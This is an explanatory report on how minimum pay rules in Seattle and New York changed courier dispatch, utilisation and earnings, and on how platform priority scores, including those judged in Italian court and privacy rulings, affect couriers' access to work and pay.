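The pay floors in Seattle and New York are evidence about dispatch, even though neither city tested a dispatch algorithm. They changed what platforms pay for couriers' time, which gave platforms new reasons to change how many couriers can log in and how orders are divided among them. The live experiments described earlier changed the matching software but not these incentives, and most of their effects were around 1% or less.

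### Seattle's minimum for each order

Seattle's law took effect on 13 January 2024 and set the minimum per offer described earlier, which counts overlapping orders once. The minimum was initially the greater of $5 or 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile. Companies owe nothing for the time between orders.

An and colleagues compared drivers who had mostly worked in Seattle with drivers elsewhere in Washington State. Their data cover August 2023 to July 2024 and come from Gridwise, an app drivers use to track their earnings across platforms. Gridwise covers about 10% of platform drivers in the state and probably overrepresents those who drive a lot.

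A driver belonged to the Seattle group if more than 80% of her delivery earnings before the law came from the city, and to the comparison group if less than 20% did. The researchers ignored trips in the surrounding county when sorting drivers, since people there could easily switch to working in Seattle. The main results cover 377 Seattle drivers and 908 comparison drivers, who had all been making more than about 20 deliveries a month.

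The estimates are differences in differences:

effect = (Seattle after − Seattle before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

For example, if waits rose from 7 to 13 minutes in Seattle and from 7 to 8 minutes elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 5 minutes. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the law, as they did in the months before it.

| Highly active Seattle drivers | Before the law | Estimated effect |
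|---|---|---|
| Base pay per order | $4.88 | +$4.09 |
| Tips per order | $5.13 | −$1.51 |
| Bonuses and later adjustments per order | $0.33 | +$0.92 |
| Total pay per order | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Orders per month | 106 | −26% |
| Monthly earnings | $1,072 | No detectable change |
| Wait between orders | 6–7 minutes | About +5 minutes |
| Utilisation | about 76% | −11 points |

(The 76% is inferred from the paper's other figures.) Pay per order rose by 34% and orders fell by 26%, so the two changes almost exactly cancelled out (1.34 × 0.74 = 0.99). Drivers earned more in the first month, when they got the higher pay and about as many orders as before, but the gain was gone from the second month on.

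An and colleagues found no sign that drivers' hours fell, so drivers don't appear to have gained by earning the same money in less time. The estimate of hours is imprecise because only DoorDash's records included all logged-in time, and the researchers had to estimate it for the other apps. The figures on waits and utilisation come only from Uber Eats and Grubhub. Drivers on those two apps also travelled about a quarter of a mile further between orders, so they didn't spend all of the extra idle time resting.

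The table understates the changes inside the city, because the "Seattle" drivers made only about half of their deliveries there. For deliveries in Seattle, average base pay rose from $5.37 to $12.52.

The apps also offered these drivers fewer batched trips after the law, as one would expect in a city with too many couriers. This explains part of the longer waits.

Pay per order rose similarly for occasional drivers, and the number of orders they delivered did not clearly fall. Their earnings may have risen by about 30%, from only $62 a month, but the change was not statistically significant.

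### How free entry can cancel a pay rise

An and colleagues explain the result with a model of free entry, in which anyone can start delivering and people compare what they would earn delivering with what they could earn elsewhere. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the model works.

Say 100 couriers share 200 orders an hour at $10 each. They make $20 an hour, the same as they could earn in other jobs. A new law then raises pay to $13 an order, and higher fees lead customers to order 10% less. The 100 couriers would now share 180 orders and make $23.40 an hour. That is more than other jobs pay, so more people log in until there are 117 couriers and hourly earnings are back to $20. If each order takes 20 minutes, utilisation has dropped from 67% to 51%. Couriers as a group receive more money for more total hours.

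In the model, a minimum per order raises a courier's earnings only if something limits entry and demand is not too sensitive to price. If orders in the example fell to 154 an hour instead of 180, the original 100 couriers would earn $20 again even if no new couriers joined. If orders fell further, they would earn less than before the law.

Flat earnings therefore don't prove that free entry was the cause, but An and colleagues have some direct evidence for it. Within three months, drivers who first appeared in the data after the law were making most of the deliveries in Seattle, while in the rest of the state established drivers still made twice as many as newcomers.

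However, relative to each region's earlier total, newcomers' deliveries grew no faster in Seattle than elsewhere. Unlike elsewhere, total deliveries fell in Seattle, and established drivers bore the whole loss. If the apps had spread the smaller number of orders evenly over the usual mix of drivers, newcomers would have lost work too. So either the higher pay attracted extra newcomers or the apps gave newcomers a larger share of the orders. The first seems more likely, since higher pay has attracted newcomers in other markets.

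An and colleagues cite a study by Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, who found that when Uber raised its rates per trip, more drivers joined, waits grew longer and hourly earnings returned to their original level.

The effect of tips is harder to fit into the model. Drivers' monthly base pay rose after the law, but a fall in tips cancelled the gain. An and colleagues write that earnings would have risen if tips had held up, but their calculation keeps the number of orders per driver fixed. If entry were completely free, better tips would have attracted even more drivers, and earnings would have returned to the same level. Tips can have a lasting effect on earnings only if entry is slow or limited.

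The study also ends six months after the law took effect. Uber Eats and Instacart had removed the option to tip at checkout in Seattle, and the researchers suggest the companies may have done so partly to turn drivers against the law. If so, the law's long-run effect on drivers could be better than its early effect.

### Seattle's own records

The Seattle Office of Labor Standards has since published fuller data in *App-Based Worker Research* (2026), which summarises records from the five largest companies, covering 92,801 workers from January 2024 to June 2025. Company pay per hour online, after expenses, rose from $15.29 in the first half of 2024 to $16.29 in the first half of 2025. Completed offers grew by 3.2% and the number of workers by 2.8%, so offers completed per worker hardly changed.

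These records can't show what the law caused, because they all date from after it took effect and include no comparison city. The office compares its average of $15.98 an hour with an outside estimate of as little as $3.17 before the law, but the two figures come from different data. The 3.2% growth in offers is measured from early 2024, so it doesn't show whether orders have returned to their level before the law.

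The $15.98 figure excludes tips, which have fallen from as much as 48.8% of earnings to about 14%. A large rise in company pay is therefore consistent with An and colleagues' finding that total earnings stayed flat.

The office argues that samples from earnings-tracking apps may contain too many experienced drivers, and that studies ending soon after the law miss the longer term. Both are fair criticisms of the Gridwise data. But even complete records from after the law can't replace a comparison with the period before it.

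### New York puts a price on waiting

New York adopted its rule in June 2023. The apps challenged it in court, and the city did not start enforcing it against Uber Eats, DoorDash and Grubhub until December. The minimum started at $17.96 an hour before tips and rose to $19.56 in April 2024 and $21.44 in April 2025.

Companies can pay for all logged-in time or pay a higher rate for trip time only. The higher rate is the minimum divided by 0.6, because average utilisation at the three big apps was 60% from January 2021 to June 2022. A company that pays the higher rate may let utilisation fall below the 53% floor in only two pay periods a year.

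DCWP requires a company to pay each courier at least the minimum rate for her trip time, but checks pay for idle time only in total across all couriers, so a courier may get less than the minimum for her own idle hours. Suppose the rate is $20 an hour and two couriers each log in for ten hours, one with nine hours of trips and the other with five. The company owes them at least $180 and $100 for their trips, and at least $400 together for all their logged-in time, so it can decide how to split the remaining $120.

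A company that keeps its couriers busy saves money by paying for all logged-in time rather than for trip time only. In late 2024, when utilisation was 83%, paying for trip time only would have cost at least $27 per logged-in hour. Actual pay averaged $19.78, just above the $19.56 minimum, so companies seem to have mostly chosen to pay for all logged-in time. Under that method, a company saves $19.56 for every idle hour it removes.

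This reverses the incentive described in the previous section, where an extra courier shortened customers' waits and cost the platform nothing. In the market with 180 orders an hour, the deliveries take 60 hours of trip time. If the platform had to pay $24 for every logged-in hour, 117 couriers would cost it $2,808 an hour, while 75 couriers, busy 80% of the time, would cost $1,800. The platform would want to cap the number who can log in. The other 42 would end up on a waitlist, because they can earn only $20 elsewhere and would be glad to work for $24.

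*From Pickup Game to Starting Lineup* (Harger, 2026) reports that the delivery apps began to cap the number of couriers who could be active at once, and that at one point Uber Eats had more than 27,000 people on its New York waitlist. Harger wrote the paper for the Chamber of Progress, a lobby group whose corporate partners include the large delivery apps.

When the city extended the rule to grocery delivery in January 2026, Instacart and Shipt asked it to drop the payment for total idle time and to drop or delay the 53% floor. Some of their workers told the city they feared losing the freedom to log on whenever they liked. The city granted only temporary exceptions, which ended in July and November 2026.

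### How quickly idle time fell

DCWP's *Restaurant Delivery App Data* and its later editions give weekly averages for five apps.

| Quarter | On-call hours per week | Utilisation | Deliveries per logged-in hour | Earnings per logged-in hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2023 | 1,032,000 | 43% | 1.38 | $10.19 |
| January–March 2024 | 560,000 | 62% | 1.89 | $19.26 |
| April–June 2024 | 291,000 | 74% | 2.35 | $22.48 |
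| July–September 2024 | 230,000 | 78% | 2.47 | $22.08 |
| October–December 2024 | 186,000 | 83% | 2.53 | $22.28 |

New York has no comparison group, and Harger mentions other changes during the period, such as immigration enforcement and the end of the pandemic's effects on the labour market. But the timing strongly suggests that the rule reduced on-call time. Couriers' on-call time stayed above 900,000 hours a week throughout 2023, then nearly halved in the first full quarter the rule was enforced.

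Idle time nearly halved again in the next quarter, after the 53% floor took effect on 1 April 2024. Until then, apps could legally pay couriers only for trip time while keeping large numbers of them waiting. Some did, which is why average pay in early 2024 was $16.95 an hour, below the $17.96 minimum.

### Where the higher hourly earnings came from

In the earnings identity, hourly earnings are the product of utilisation, deliveries per trip hour and earnings per delivery. DCWP's *Restaurant Delivery App Data* shows that in New York, between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024, on-call hours fell by 82% and deliveries per logged-in hour rose from 1.42 to 2.53.

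| | October–December 2023 | October–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 46% | 83% |
| Deliveries per trip hour | 3.10 | 3.06 |
| Earnings per delivery | $8.54 | $8.79 |
| Earnings per logged-in hour | $12.12 | $22.28 |

Nearly all of the 84% rise in hourly earnings came from couriers spending less of their logged-in time without an order. They completed no more deliveries per hour of trip time than before, so faster routes and shorter waits at restaurants can't explain the gain.

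New York's apps batched slightly more orders. Every 100 accepted offers contained about 102 deliveries in late 2023 and 105 a year later. These counts understate batching because they miss orders that a courier adds in a separate offer during a trip. In Seattle, by contrast, drivers were less likely to get batched offers. The difference makes sense if New York's apps were trying to use fewer couriers while Seattle's had more than they needed.

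Both the choice of quarters and the way the apps count hours distort this comparison.

Enforcement began on 4 December 2023, so pay had already risen for the last few weeks of the starting quarter. A comparison that starts in July–September 2023 avoids this. The latest full quarter with the necessary detail is April–June 2025. DCWP's notice gives figures for both quarters, in a series with slightly higher totals than the five-app figures above.

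| | July–September 2023 | April–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 44% | 80% |
| Deliveries per trip hour | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| Earnings per delivery | $7.42 | $9.45 |
| Earnings per logged-in hour | $10.48 | $24.03 |

In this comparison, earnings per delivery rise by 27% instead of 3%, but utilisation still accounts for more of the increase in hourly earnings. If only utilisation had changed, hourly earnings would have risen by $8.66 instead of $13.55, to about $19.14. The comparison sets a summer quarter against a spring one, but the five-app figures for April–June 2023 and April–June 2024 show the same pattern, with utilisation rising from 43% to 74% and earnings per delivery from $7.62 to $9.58.

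**Time with two apps open is counted twice.** If a courier has two apps open for an hour, spends 45 minutes on trips and earns $24, the apps together report two logged-in hours. Her utilisation therefore appears to be 37.5% and her earnings $12 an hour. If she then closes one app and gets the same work from the other, the figures rise to 75% and $24, although her trip time and earnings haven't changed.

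DCWP expects the rule to reduce multi-apping, so less multi-apping probably explains some of the measured gain, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. To account for the whole rise in utilisation, couriers would have had to keep a second app open for about 83% of their working time in 2023 and none of it in 2025. In An and colleagues' Washington data, only about 15% of drivers used more than one delivery app on a given day. Even if reduced multi-apping did explain the whole rise in utilisation, true hourly earnings would still have risen from about $19 to $24.

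Total earnings don't have this problem, because each dollar is counted once. They rose 58%, from $19.5 million to $30.9 million a week, while deliveries rose 24%.

### Tips, fees and the rise to $27.32

Earnings per delivery rose, and a much larger share of them came from company pay rather than tips. Between the two quarters in the second table, company pay per delivery rose by $4.70, from $3.58 to $8.28, while tips fell by $2.67, from $3.84 to $1.18.

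Most of the fall in tips came from a change in the apps' design. In the week the rule took effect, Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the tipping option to after checkout. Their average tip fell from $3.66 to 93 cents within a week, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026), a transport news site. On apps that kept the option at checkout, tips later averaged $2.17.

In New York, fees rose by $2.06 per delivery, but tips fell by more, so customers paid less in total for the two, $8.16 instead of $8.76. That may help explain why they kept ordering. The apps also absorbed part of the cost, as the gap between the fees they collected and what they paid couriers shrank by $2.11 per delivery. In Seattle, several apps added a fee of about $5 per order, which was probably more than customers saved on tips.

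Since 26 January 2026, New York has required apps to offer customers the option to tip before or during checkout. DCWP's *Delivery apps tried to take away workers' tips* (2026) reports that average tips rose from $1.18 to $2.29 per delivery in the following four weeks. By July, hourly earnings including tips had reached $27.32.

The last part of that increase, from $24.03 to $27.32, had little to do with idle time. At the mid-2025 rate of 2.54 deliveries an hour, an extra $1.11 per delivery adds about $2.80 an hour. The minimum also rose by 69 cents, to $22.13. Together these are enough to account for the rise.

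All of these figures rely on what the apps report, and couriers did not always receive the money on time or at all. The NYC Mayor's Office (2026) reports in *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* that DoorDash agreed in September 2026 to a $131.5 million settlement for underpaying more than 260,000 workers. Just over $115 million of that goes to the workers, covering the missing pay and additional compensation. The underpayment is serious for those affected but too small to reverse the overall increase in pay, since DCWP credits the minimum with more than $2 billion in additional pay.

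### Did the gains come from shutting people out?

Harger accepts that active couriers earn much more, but argues that this is mainly because other people can no longer get access to the work. She argues that those who lost access are missing out on money they would otherwise have made. An earlier study by the economist James Parrott, who advised the city on the rule, had treated the smaller workforce largely as a side effect.

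In his reply, the Center for New York City Affairs' *How New York Improved Worker Earnings*, Parrott accepts that the rule made companies manage the number of couriers and considers this its purpose. In his view, the apps had kept a surplus of workers, who bought and maintained e-bikes but never had enough work for all of them to earn decent pay.

The city's data support Harger's account of 2024 better than her account of the whole period. Both of the comparisons above show weekly deliveries per active courier rising by about 32%, for different reasons:

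| | Active couriers | Weekly deliveries | Deliveries per active courier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to late 2024 | −23% | +2% | +32% |
| Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | −6% | +24% | +32% |

In the first year, nearly all of the gain came from dividing the same work among fewer couriers, but by mid-2025 most of it came from growth in orders. Harger's figures show a 30% rise in deliveries since early 2022, although she writes that the volume of work "did not expand dramatically".

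Her main figure for the fall in active couriers, from 87,000 to 59,000, also compares early 2022 with the low point in 2024. About 9,000 of that 28,000 drop had occurred by the quarter before enforcement began. Parrott counts 76,000 active couriers just before the rule and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Some of the decline may also come from couriers dropping a second app.

The Chamber's summary page first cited the Uber Eats waitlist, and a later version, Chamber of Progress (2026), says that more than 42,000 workers are "locked out". That figure comes from the drop in the number of couriers who logged in, including those who never accepted an order. The number who were online in a given week but made no trips fell from about 31,000 in mid-2023 to about 2,400 in mid-2025. Many of the 42,000 were therefore earning nothing from the app in a typical week, or were working on another app.

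The 27,000 names on the waitlist show that many people wanted to work at the new rates and couldn't, but they aren't a count of lost jobs, since they can include new applicants and people already working for a competitor. Nobody has published data that follow individual New York couriers through the change, so it isn't known how much those who lost access had been earning or what they did next. Harger thinks part-timers lost most. Streetsblog NYC (2024) reported that the new scheduling limits also hurt people whose only income came from the apps.

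### Why the two cities differed

| | Seattle | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What the minimum covers | Time and distance on each offer | All logged-in time, or a higher rate for trip time with a utilisation floor |
| What an extra idle courier costs the platform | Nothing directly | About $20 an hour, or a risk of falling below the floor |
| Entry | Apps kept adding drivers | Apps capped logins and kept waitlists |
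| Utilisation | Down 11 points for highly active drivers | Up from 44% to 80% |
| Tips per delivery | Down $1.51 from $5.13 | Down $2.67 from $3.84, then partly restored |
| Earnings | Monthly earnings unchanged | Hourly earnings up from $10.48 to $24.03 |

The Seattle results are estimated effects on one group of drivers, while New York's are simple before-and-after averages, so the sizes aren't directly comparable. But idle time moved in opposite directions in the two cities, and the changes are too large to be explained by this difference in method.

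Tips can't explain the contrast, because they fell in both cities and by more in New York. Harger suggests that New York's denser market gave the apps more room to improve their routes, but better routes should have raised deliveries per trip hour, which stayed the same. Harger also suggests that the city's gradual phase-in of its minimum explains the difference, but the first step was steep, from average pay of about $5 an hour to a minimum of $17.96.

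Parrott's explanation, that New York restricted entry and Seattle didn't, fits the data better. New York's rule makes companies pay for idle time or keep it low, and the companies chose to limit logins, though the rule itself doesn't cap the number of couriers. The companies could have limited logins in Seattle too, but they had little reason to because the extra waiting cost them nothing.

Even so, pay per hour online ranges from $12.09 to $25.37 among Seattle's companies. The Office of Labor Standards attributes this mainly to differences in unpaid time between offers, which are considerable even among the three companies that deliver meals. The company with the highest hourly pay schedules its offers in advance.

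## Does dispatch favour some couriers over others?

Some platforms give certain workers priority, and those workers earn more than others in the same hour. The clearest measurements are from ride-hailing, where the gap is about 8%, and freight, where it is about 15%. In food delivery, Italian legal documents show that Deliveroo and Glovo let couriers with high scores book shifts before others, but the documents don't measure the effect on hourly pay.

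### Unequal pay without favouritism

Couriers' earnings can differ widely even when dispatch treats them alike. Suppose couriers in a city normally earn $28 an hour at dinner and $16 in the afternoon, and three of them, Ana, Ben and Carla, each work 25 hours a week. The software treats Ana and Ben identically but gives Carla lower priority, which cuts her hourly earnings by 10%.

| | Dinner hours | Afternoon hours | Weekly earnings | Average per hour |
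|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 5 | $640 | $25.60 |
| Ben | 5 | 20 | $460 | $18.40 |
| Carla | 20 | 5 | $576 | $23.04 |

Ana earns 39% more per hour than Ben only because she works more dinners. The rule disadvantages Carla, yet she earns 25% more than Ben, so comparing these averages would identify the wrong courier as disadvantaged.

It is better to compare couriers who work in the same hour and area, though they may still differ in speed, vehicle and which orders they refuse. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, lists factors that Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary, told inspectors it uses to assign orders. They include the pickup and drop-off points, the courier's vehicle and its maximum distance, other orders from the same store, the phone's battery and the cash the courier is carrying. A cyclist may therefore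 get fewer long orders than a motorcyclist even if the system doesn't rank couriers.

Comparing couriers within the same hour can also miss real favouritism. If Ben works afternoons because higher-ranked couriers have already taken the dinner shifts, the ranking caused his low pay, even though he earns as much as anyone else working the same hours.

Binns, Stein and Datta (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, inequality between drivers rose, pay fell and drivers waited longer for jobs. Pay and job allocation also became less predictable, so the rise in inequality alone doesn't show that Uber's software favoured particular drivers.

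In *Rideshare Transparency* (2024), some ride-hailing drivers suspect that the app favours newcomers, and one reports going to the bottom of the queue after logging off to work for another app. They may be right, but their accounts are similarly hard to check because drivers don't see the offers that others receive.

### How a ranking decides who works

When two equally close couriers would both take an order, a platform can give it to the one it ranks higher. It can also let higher-ranked couriers book shifts first. The ranking may depend on customer ratings, declined offers, missed shifts, total deliveries or hours worked. Researchers have designed assignment rules with the opposite aim, such as *FairFoody* (2022), which is meant to even out couriers' incomes.

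Dispatch priority matters most when couriers have time to spare. Suppose ten couriers are logged in and each can make three deliveries an hour. With 30 orders an hour, everyone makes three deliveries, whatever the ranking. With 21, an equal split gives each courier 2.1. If five couriers always get orders first, they make three each and the other five make only 1.2. At $8 a delivery, the first group earns $24 an hour and the second earns $9.60, although the average is still $16.80.

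Real gaps should be smaller, because distance also affects who gets an order. But the example shows why a ranking affects pay more when there is a surplus of couriers, which free entry tends to produce. When a platform limits logins instead, as the apps did in New York, who can log in can matter more than who gets each order.

### Ride-hailing: daytime pay depends on night work

Chen, Luo and Yuan (2024), in *Driving the Drivers*, studied a ride-hailing platform that told its drivers about the priority rule. The app showed each driver their score, the share of drivers in the city who scored lower, and a note explaining that higher scores brought higher priority. The score was the total of the points a driver had earned in the previous 30 days, and drivers earned more points per hour at times when the platform especially wanted them to work.

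Chen and colleagues obtained records of all completed trips in a large Asian city in December 2018. The records for the platform they studied cover 40,104 drivers and about 4.2 million hours of driving. They couldn't see the actual scores, so they divided drivers by schedule. They called a driver "high-performing" if she worked at least two hours in a row at midday or at night on at least eight of the month's 21 workdays. About 59% of drivers qualified. "Regular" is a better word for these drivers, because the label describes their schedules, not the quality of their driving.

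Regular drivers earned 8.2% more than other drivers in the same hour. They received 7.1% more orders, waited about two minutes less per hour and had slightly fewer passengers cancel.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the regular drivers were simply better at the job:

- **Place:** Comparing drivers in the same square kilometre and the same 15 minutes barely changed the gap.
- **Refusing trips:** Regular drivers cancelled less often than others, so they weren't earning more by dropping bad trips.
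- **Speed:** They drove 0.5% faster, which could explain only about a sixteenth of the difference.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The check on location used only drivers who had also been active in the previous hour, and their gap was 2.7 units of local currency instead of 3.9. Some of the 8% may therefore come from how a driver's first hour goes. Another method used weather changes in drivers' home towns to predict who would become a regular driver, and it gave a gap of 9 units. That seems too large to come from priority alone, since migrants who leave home because of bad harvests may differ from other drivers in many ways.

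When drivers worked mattered much more for hourly pay than how long they worked. Working 172 hours a month rather than 27 was associated with only 0.9% higher hourly pay, while spending 72% of hours in the favoured periods rather than 55% was associated with 6.4% higher hourly pay. Two people who drive equally well at 8 a.m. can therefore earn different amounts if only one of them also drives at night.

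Favouring drivers who also work unpopular hours can be efficient for the platform. In an invented example, a driver earns $20 an hour. At midday she values her time at $15, so an hour's work leaves her $5 better off. At night she values it at $23 and would rather stay at home. The platform could raise night pay to $23 or give midday orders only to people who also work at night. Under the second option, she gains $5 at midday and loses $3 at night, which still leaves her $2 better off than if she did neither. The platform fills the night shift without raising pay, but she loses $3 of the benefit she used to get from midday work, and someone who can work only at midday loses the whole $5.

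According to the study's model of the market, removing priority would reduce platform revenue by about 12% if fares stayed fixed. If the platform could adjust fares, they would rise by 7.8%. About a tenth of drivers would switch to more flexible schedules, and their surplus, meaning the value they get from driving beyond their next-best option, would rise by 3.5%. Drivers from outside the city would lose from the change because they tend to work long hours anyway.

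These estimates depend on simplifying assumptions. For instance, drivers in the model choose each morning whether to work regular hours, but the real score takes a month to build up. Still, the study gives good evidence that a priority rule can penalise irregular hours even when fares are the same for everyone.

### Freight: priority for drivers with strong records

The 15% gap comes from a Chinese freight platform, which is also outside food delivery. *More Than a Match* (Chen and Sun, 2025) used two weeks of data from August 2022, covering 34,802 delivery requests and 3,124 drivers in one city. Drivers apply for a job, and if several apply, the platform chooses one. The customer then sees the driver's record and can cancel without penalty.

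The data include everyone who applied for each job as well as the winner, so the researchers could tell drivers who lost a job from those who never wanted it. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the winners and found that the platform favoured drivers with higher behaviour scores, better ratings, more completed orders and longer tenure. They used the results to score every driver and split them into two equal groups.

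In the same hour, high-score drivers earned about RMB4 more than low-score drivers, who averaged RMB27. Customers were also about four percentage points more likely to accept a high-score driver. This supports prioritising high-score drivers on efficiency grounds, because fewer cancelled matches mean less wasted time for both customers and drivers.

However, the 15% probably overstates the effect of the ranking itself. High-score drivers received only about 0.02 more orders per hour. At the average price of RMB88, these extra orders are worth about RMB1.9 an hour, less than half the gap. Fewer cancellations and longer or better-paid jobs presumably account for the rest. The comparison doesn't control for location or vehicle, and experienced drivers may be better at choosing which jobs to apply for.

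In a simulation, choosing drivers at random from the applicants reduced the platform's commission revenue by 3.5%. High-score drivers' surplus fell by 2.4%, while low-score drivers' surplus rose by about 2%. Chen and Sun also found that giving high-score drivers stronger priority raises revenue only up to a point. Beyond that, so many low-score drivers stop working that the platform loses more orders than it saves through better matches.

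The quality argument seems weaker in food delivery, where customers don't usually get to approve their courier. The scheduling argument seems stronger, because orders bunch at mealtimes and platforms need couriers then. Couriers who can't work weekend evenings are therefore the most likely to lose out.

### When the software also sets each courier's pay

A platform could also treat couriers differently in the pay it offers them. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Order Assignment and Payment Setting on Food-Delivery Platforms*, by Zhao and Li, simulates such a platform using food-delivery data from Hong Kong. The software learns to maximise profit by choosing which orders to bundle, who gets them and how much to offer. It bases these choices partly on which offers each courier has accepted or rejected before.

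The simulated couriers have different reservation values, meaning the lowest pay they will accept. At peak times, the software gave couriers with high reservation values more orders, at higher pay per minute, even though they cost more. Yet these couriers earned less per hour than those who would accept lower pay.

Trip length explains this. Long trips bring in the most revenue, so the software gave them to couriers who were likely to accept. Pickier couriers got short trips and spent less of each hour on paid work. To use invented numbers, a courier who makes two 25-minute trips in an hour at 40 cents a minute earns $20, while one who makes three 12-minute trips at 50 cents a minute earns $18.

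In the simulation, the couriers with the most orders earned less, so counting orders isn't enough to detect favouritism. Unequal treatment can also arise without anyone designing it, since the software was set only to maximise profit. Zhao and Li don't show that any real platform sets pay this way, and their results for peak hours may not hold at quieter times, when long trips are less of a priority.

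### What the Italian cases established

The most detailed public evidence on food couriers comes from Italy, and most of it concerns booking shifts. In an order of 31 December 2020, the Tribunale di Bologna, the city's court, ruled on a complaint by three trade unions against Deliveroo. Both sides largely agreed on how the system worked. Every Monday, couriers booked shifts for the following week in three groups:

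| Booking opened | Who could book |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | The 15% of couriers with the best statistics |
| 15:00 | The next 25% |
| 17:00 | Everyone else |

The statistics measured reliability and participation. A courier's reliability score fell when she booked a shift and didn't log in within its first 15 minutes, and her participation score rose when she made herself available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday.

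A courier who had been in all three groups testified that he could book up to 40 hours in the first, 13 to 17 in the second and one or two in the third. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that early booking can matter far more than an 8% or 15% gap in hourly pay. Couriers could also log in without a booking if a shift still had room, though this courier said he had never managed to.

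Deliveroo's system ignored almost all reasons for missing a shift, so being on strike, ill or caring for a sick child lowered a courier's reliability statistic just as simply not turning up did. The court found that this was indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. It noted that Deliveroo corrected the statistics after certain accidents and technical failures, so the company could have made other exceptions. It awarded the unions €50,000. Deliveroo had already stopped using the statistics for booking on 2 November 2020.

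The court declared Deliveroo's booking system discriminatory. It didn't rule that Frank, the company's software for assigning orders, favoured anyone. The ruling is still often taken to be about dispatch, and a headline in Fondazione Marco Biagi's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020) even calls Frank a discriminatory algorithm. Deliveroo told the court that Frank had nothing to do with the statistics. The court didn't need to calculate how much couriers had lost, because a potential disadvantage was enough under the law.

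Foodinho assigned shifts using an "excellence score". Portolano Cavallo's *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence* lists the weights. In June 2021, the data protection authority fined the company €2.6 million and told it to check that its booking and assignment algorithms didn't discriminate, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021). By the time of the 2024 decision against the company, the score's formula had changed and the weights varied by city.

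| Part of the score | 2021 decision | Florence, 2024 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 10% | 45% |
| Customer ratings | 15% | 33% |
| Work at high-demand times | 35% | 17% |
| Missed shifts | Not listed | 5% |
| Ratings from restaurants and shops | 5% | Not listed |
| "Platform productivity" | 35% | Not listed |

Each part of the Florence formula runs from 0 to 5. Suppose a courier has perfect ratings and never misses a shift, but works only short weekday lunches. She scores 5 for ratings, 5 for attendance, 1 for orders delivered and 0 for high-demand times, which were usually Saturday and Sunday dinners. Her total is 0.33 × 5 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.17 × 0 = 2.35. A courier with the same ratings and attendance who also works long days and every weekend could score 5.

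The score covered the last 28 days on which a courier used the platform, so days off didn't count against her directly. Short shifts did count against her, and a low score could make longer shifts harder to book. The software also adjusted each courier's score by comparing her with others in the city, which could magnify small differences in performance. If everyone's total fell between 4 and 5, it stretched that range to 0–5, so a courier on 4.5 would drop to 2.5.

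A Turin court found in 2024 that the score gave couriers priority access to the booking calendar and that the system was fully automated. The company had argued that its staff intervened, for instance by adding places to a shift. Garante Privacy agreed with the courts on automation. It also rejected the company's claim that the score carried no risk of discrimination, reasoning that customers' ratings can reflect prejudice and that delivery targets can disadvantage people because of their age, sex or health.

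The authority identified this as a risk but didn't measure a gap in ratings or pay between groups. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) reports that the authority fined Foodinho €5 million and required safeguards against discriminatory use of customer feedback. Foodinho's list of factors in order assignment doesn't mention the excellence score, but the list gives only examples. The decision therefore confirms that highly rated couriers got priority in booking, but doesn't establish whether they also got better orders once at work.

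### Will the Platform Work Directive reveal how orders are assigned?

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, should make dispatch rules easier to examine. Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk* says the directive requires platforms to be open about how they use algorithms to manage work, and humans to take or review decisions that greatly affect working conditions. National governments decide much of the detail.

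Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and several were likely to miss that date. Germany was still drafting its legislation in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). In August, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) described progress across the EU as slow. The main Czech provisions were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month after the deadline.

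If platforms disclosed their rules, a courier could learn why she can't book until 17:00, or whether refusing an order lowers her priority. To measure how much she loses, researchers would need records of offers, hours and earnings for couriers with different scores who were working at the same time and place.

Italy's experience suggests that getting companies even to explain their rules may take years of enforcement. Since August 2022, Italian law has required companies to tell workers about the logic and main parameters of automated systems that manage them, and about any potentially discriminatory effects. By the end of that year, 7,405 people had started delivering for Foodinho without receiving this information. The company issued its first notice in May 2023 and a revised one in February 2024, but the authority found that both left out required details, including possible discriminatory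 effects.

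## Can dispatch share work more equally, and at what cost?

In simulations, dispatch software can nearly equalize couriers' hourly earnings while adding less than a minute to the average delivery. The tradeoff is that couriers ride further, the platform pays more, or fewer people can log in.

Software that only minimises cost tends to concentrate the work. In the experiments in *Online Vehicle Routing with Pickups and Deliveries under Time-Dependent Travel-Time Constraints* (2024), the lowest-cost assignments gave a few workers most of the requests and left some with none. The paper's remedy is to favour workers who have travelled less so far, even when someone else could do the job at lower cost, though distance travelled is only one measure of a fair share.

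### Three meanings of a fair share

Suppose three couriers are finishing their shifts, and one last order, worth $8, could go to any of them. The platform guarantees $12 per logged-in hour and makes up any shortfall. The hours below include the time needed for the last order.

| Courier | Logged-in hours | Earned so far | Per hour | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 8 | $88 | $11.00 | $8 |
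| Eli | 4 | $42 | $10.50 | $6 |
| Farah | 2 | $30 | $15.00 | None |

If the aim is equal income, Farah should get the order because she has earned the least. If the aim is equal income per logged-in hour, it should go to Eli, who has the lowest hourly rate. A guaranteed minimum doesn't require any particular assignment, since the platform can pay the shortfalls whoever gets the order. But a platform that wants to keep those payments low will choose Dina, because giving her the order saves it $8, compared with $6 for Eli and nothing for Farah.

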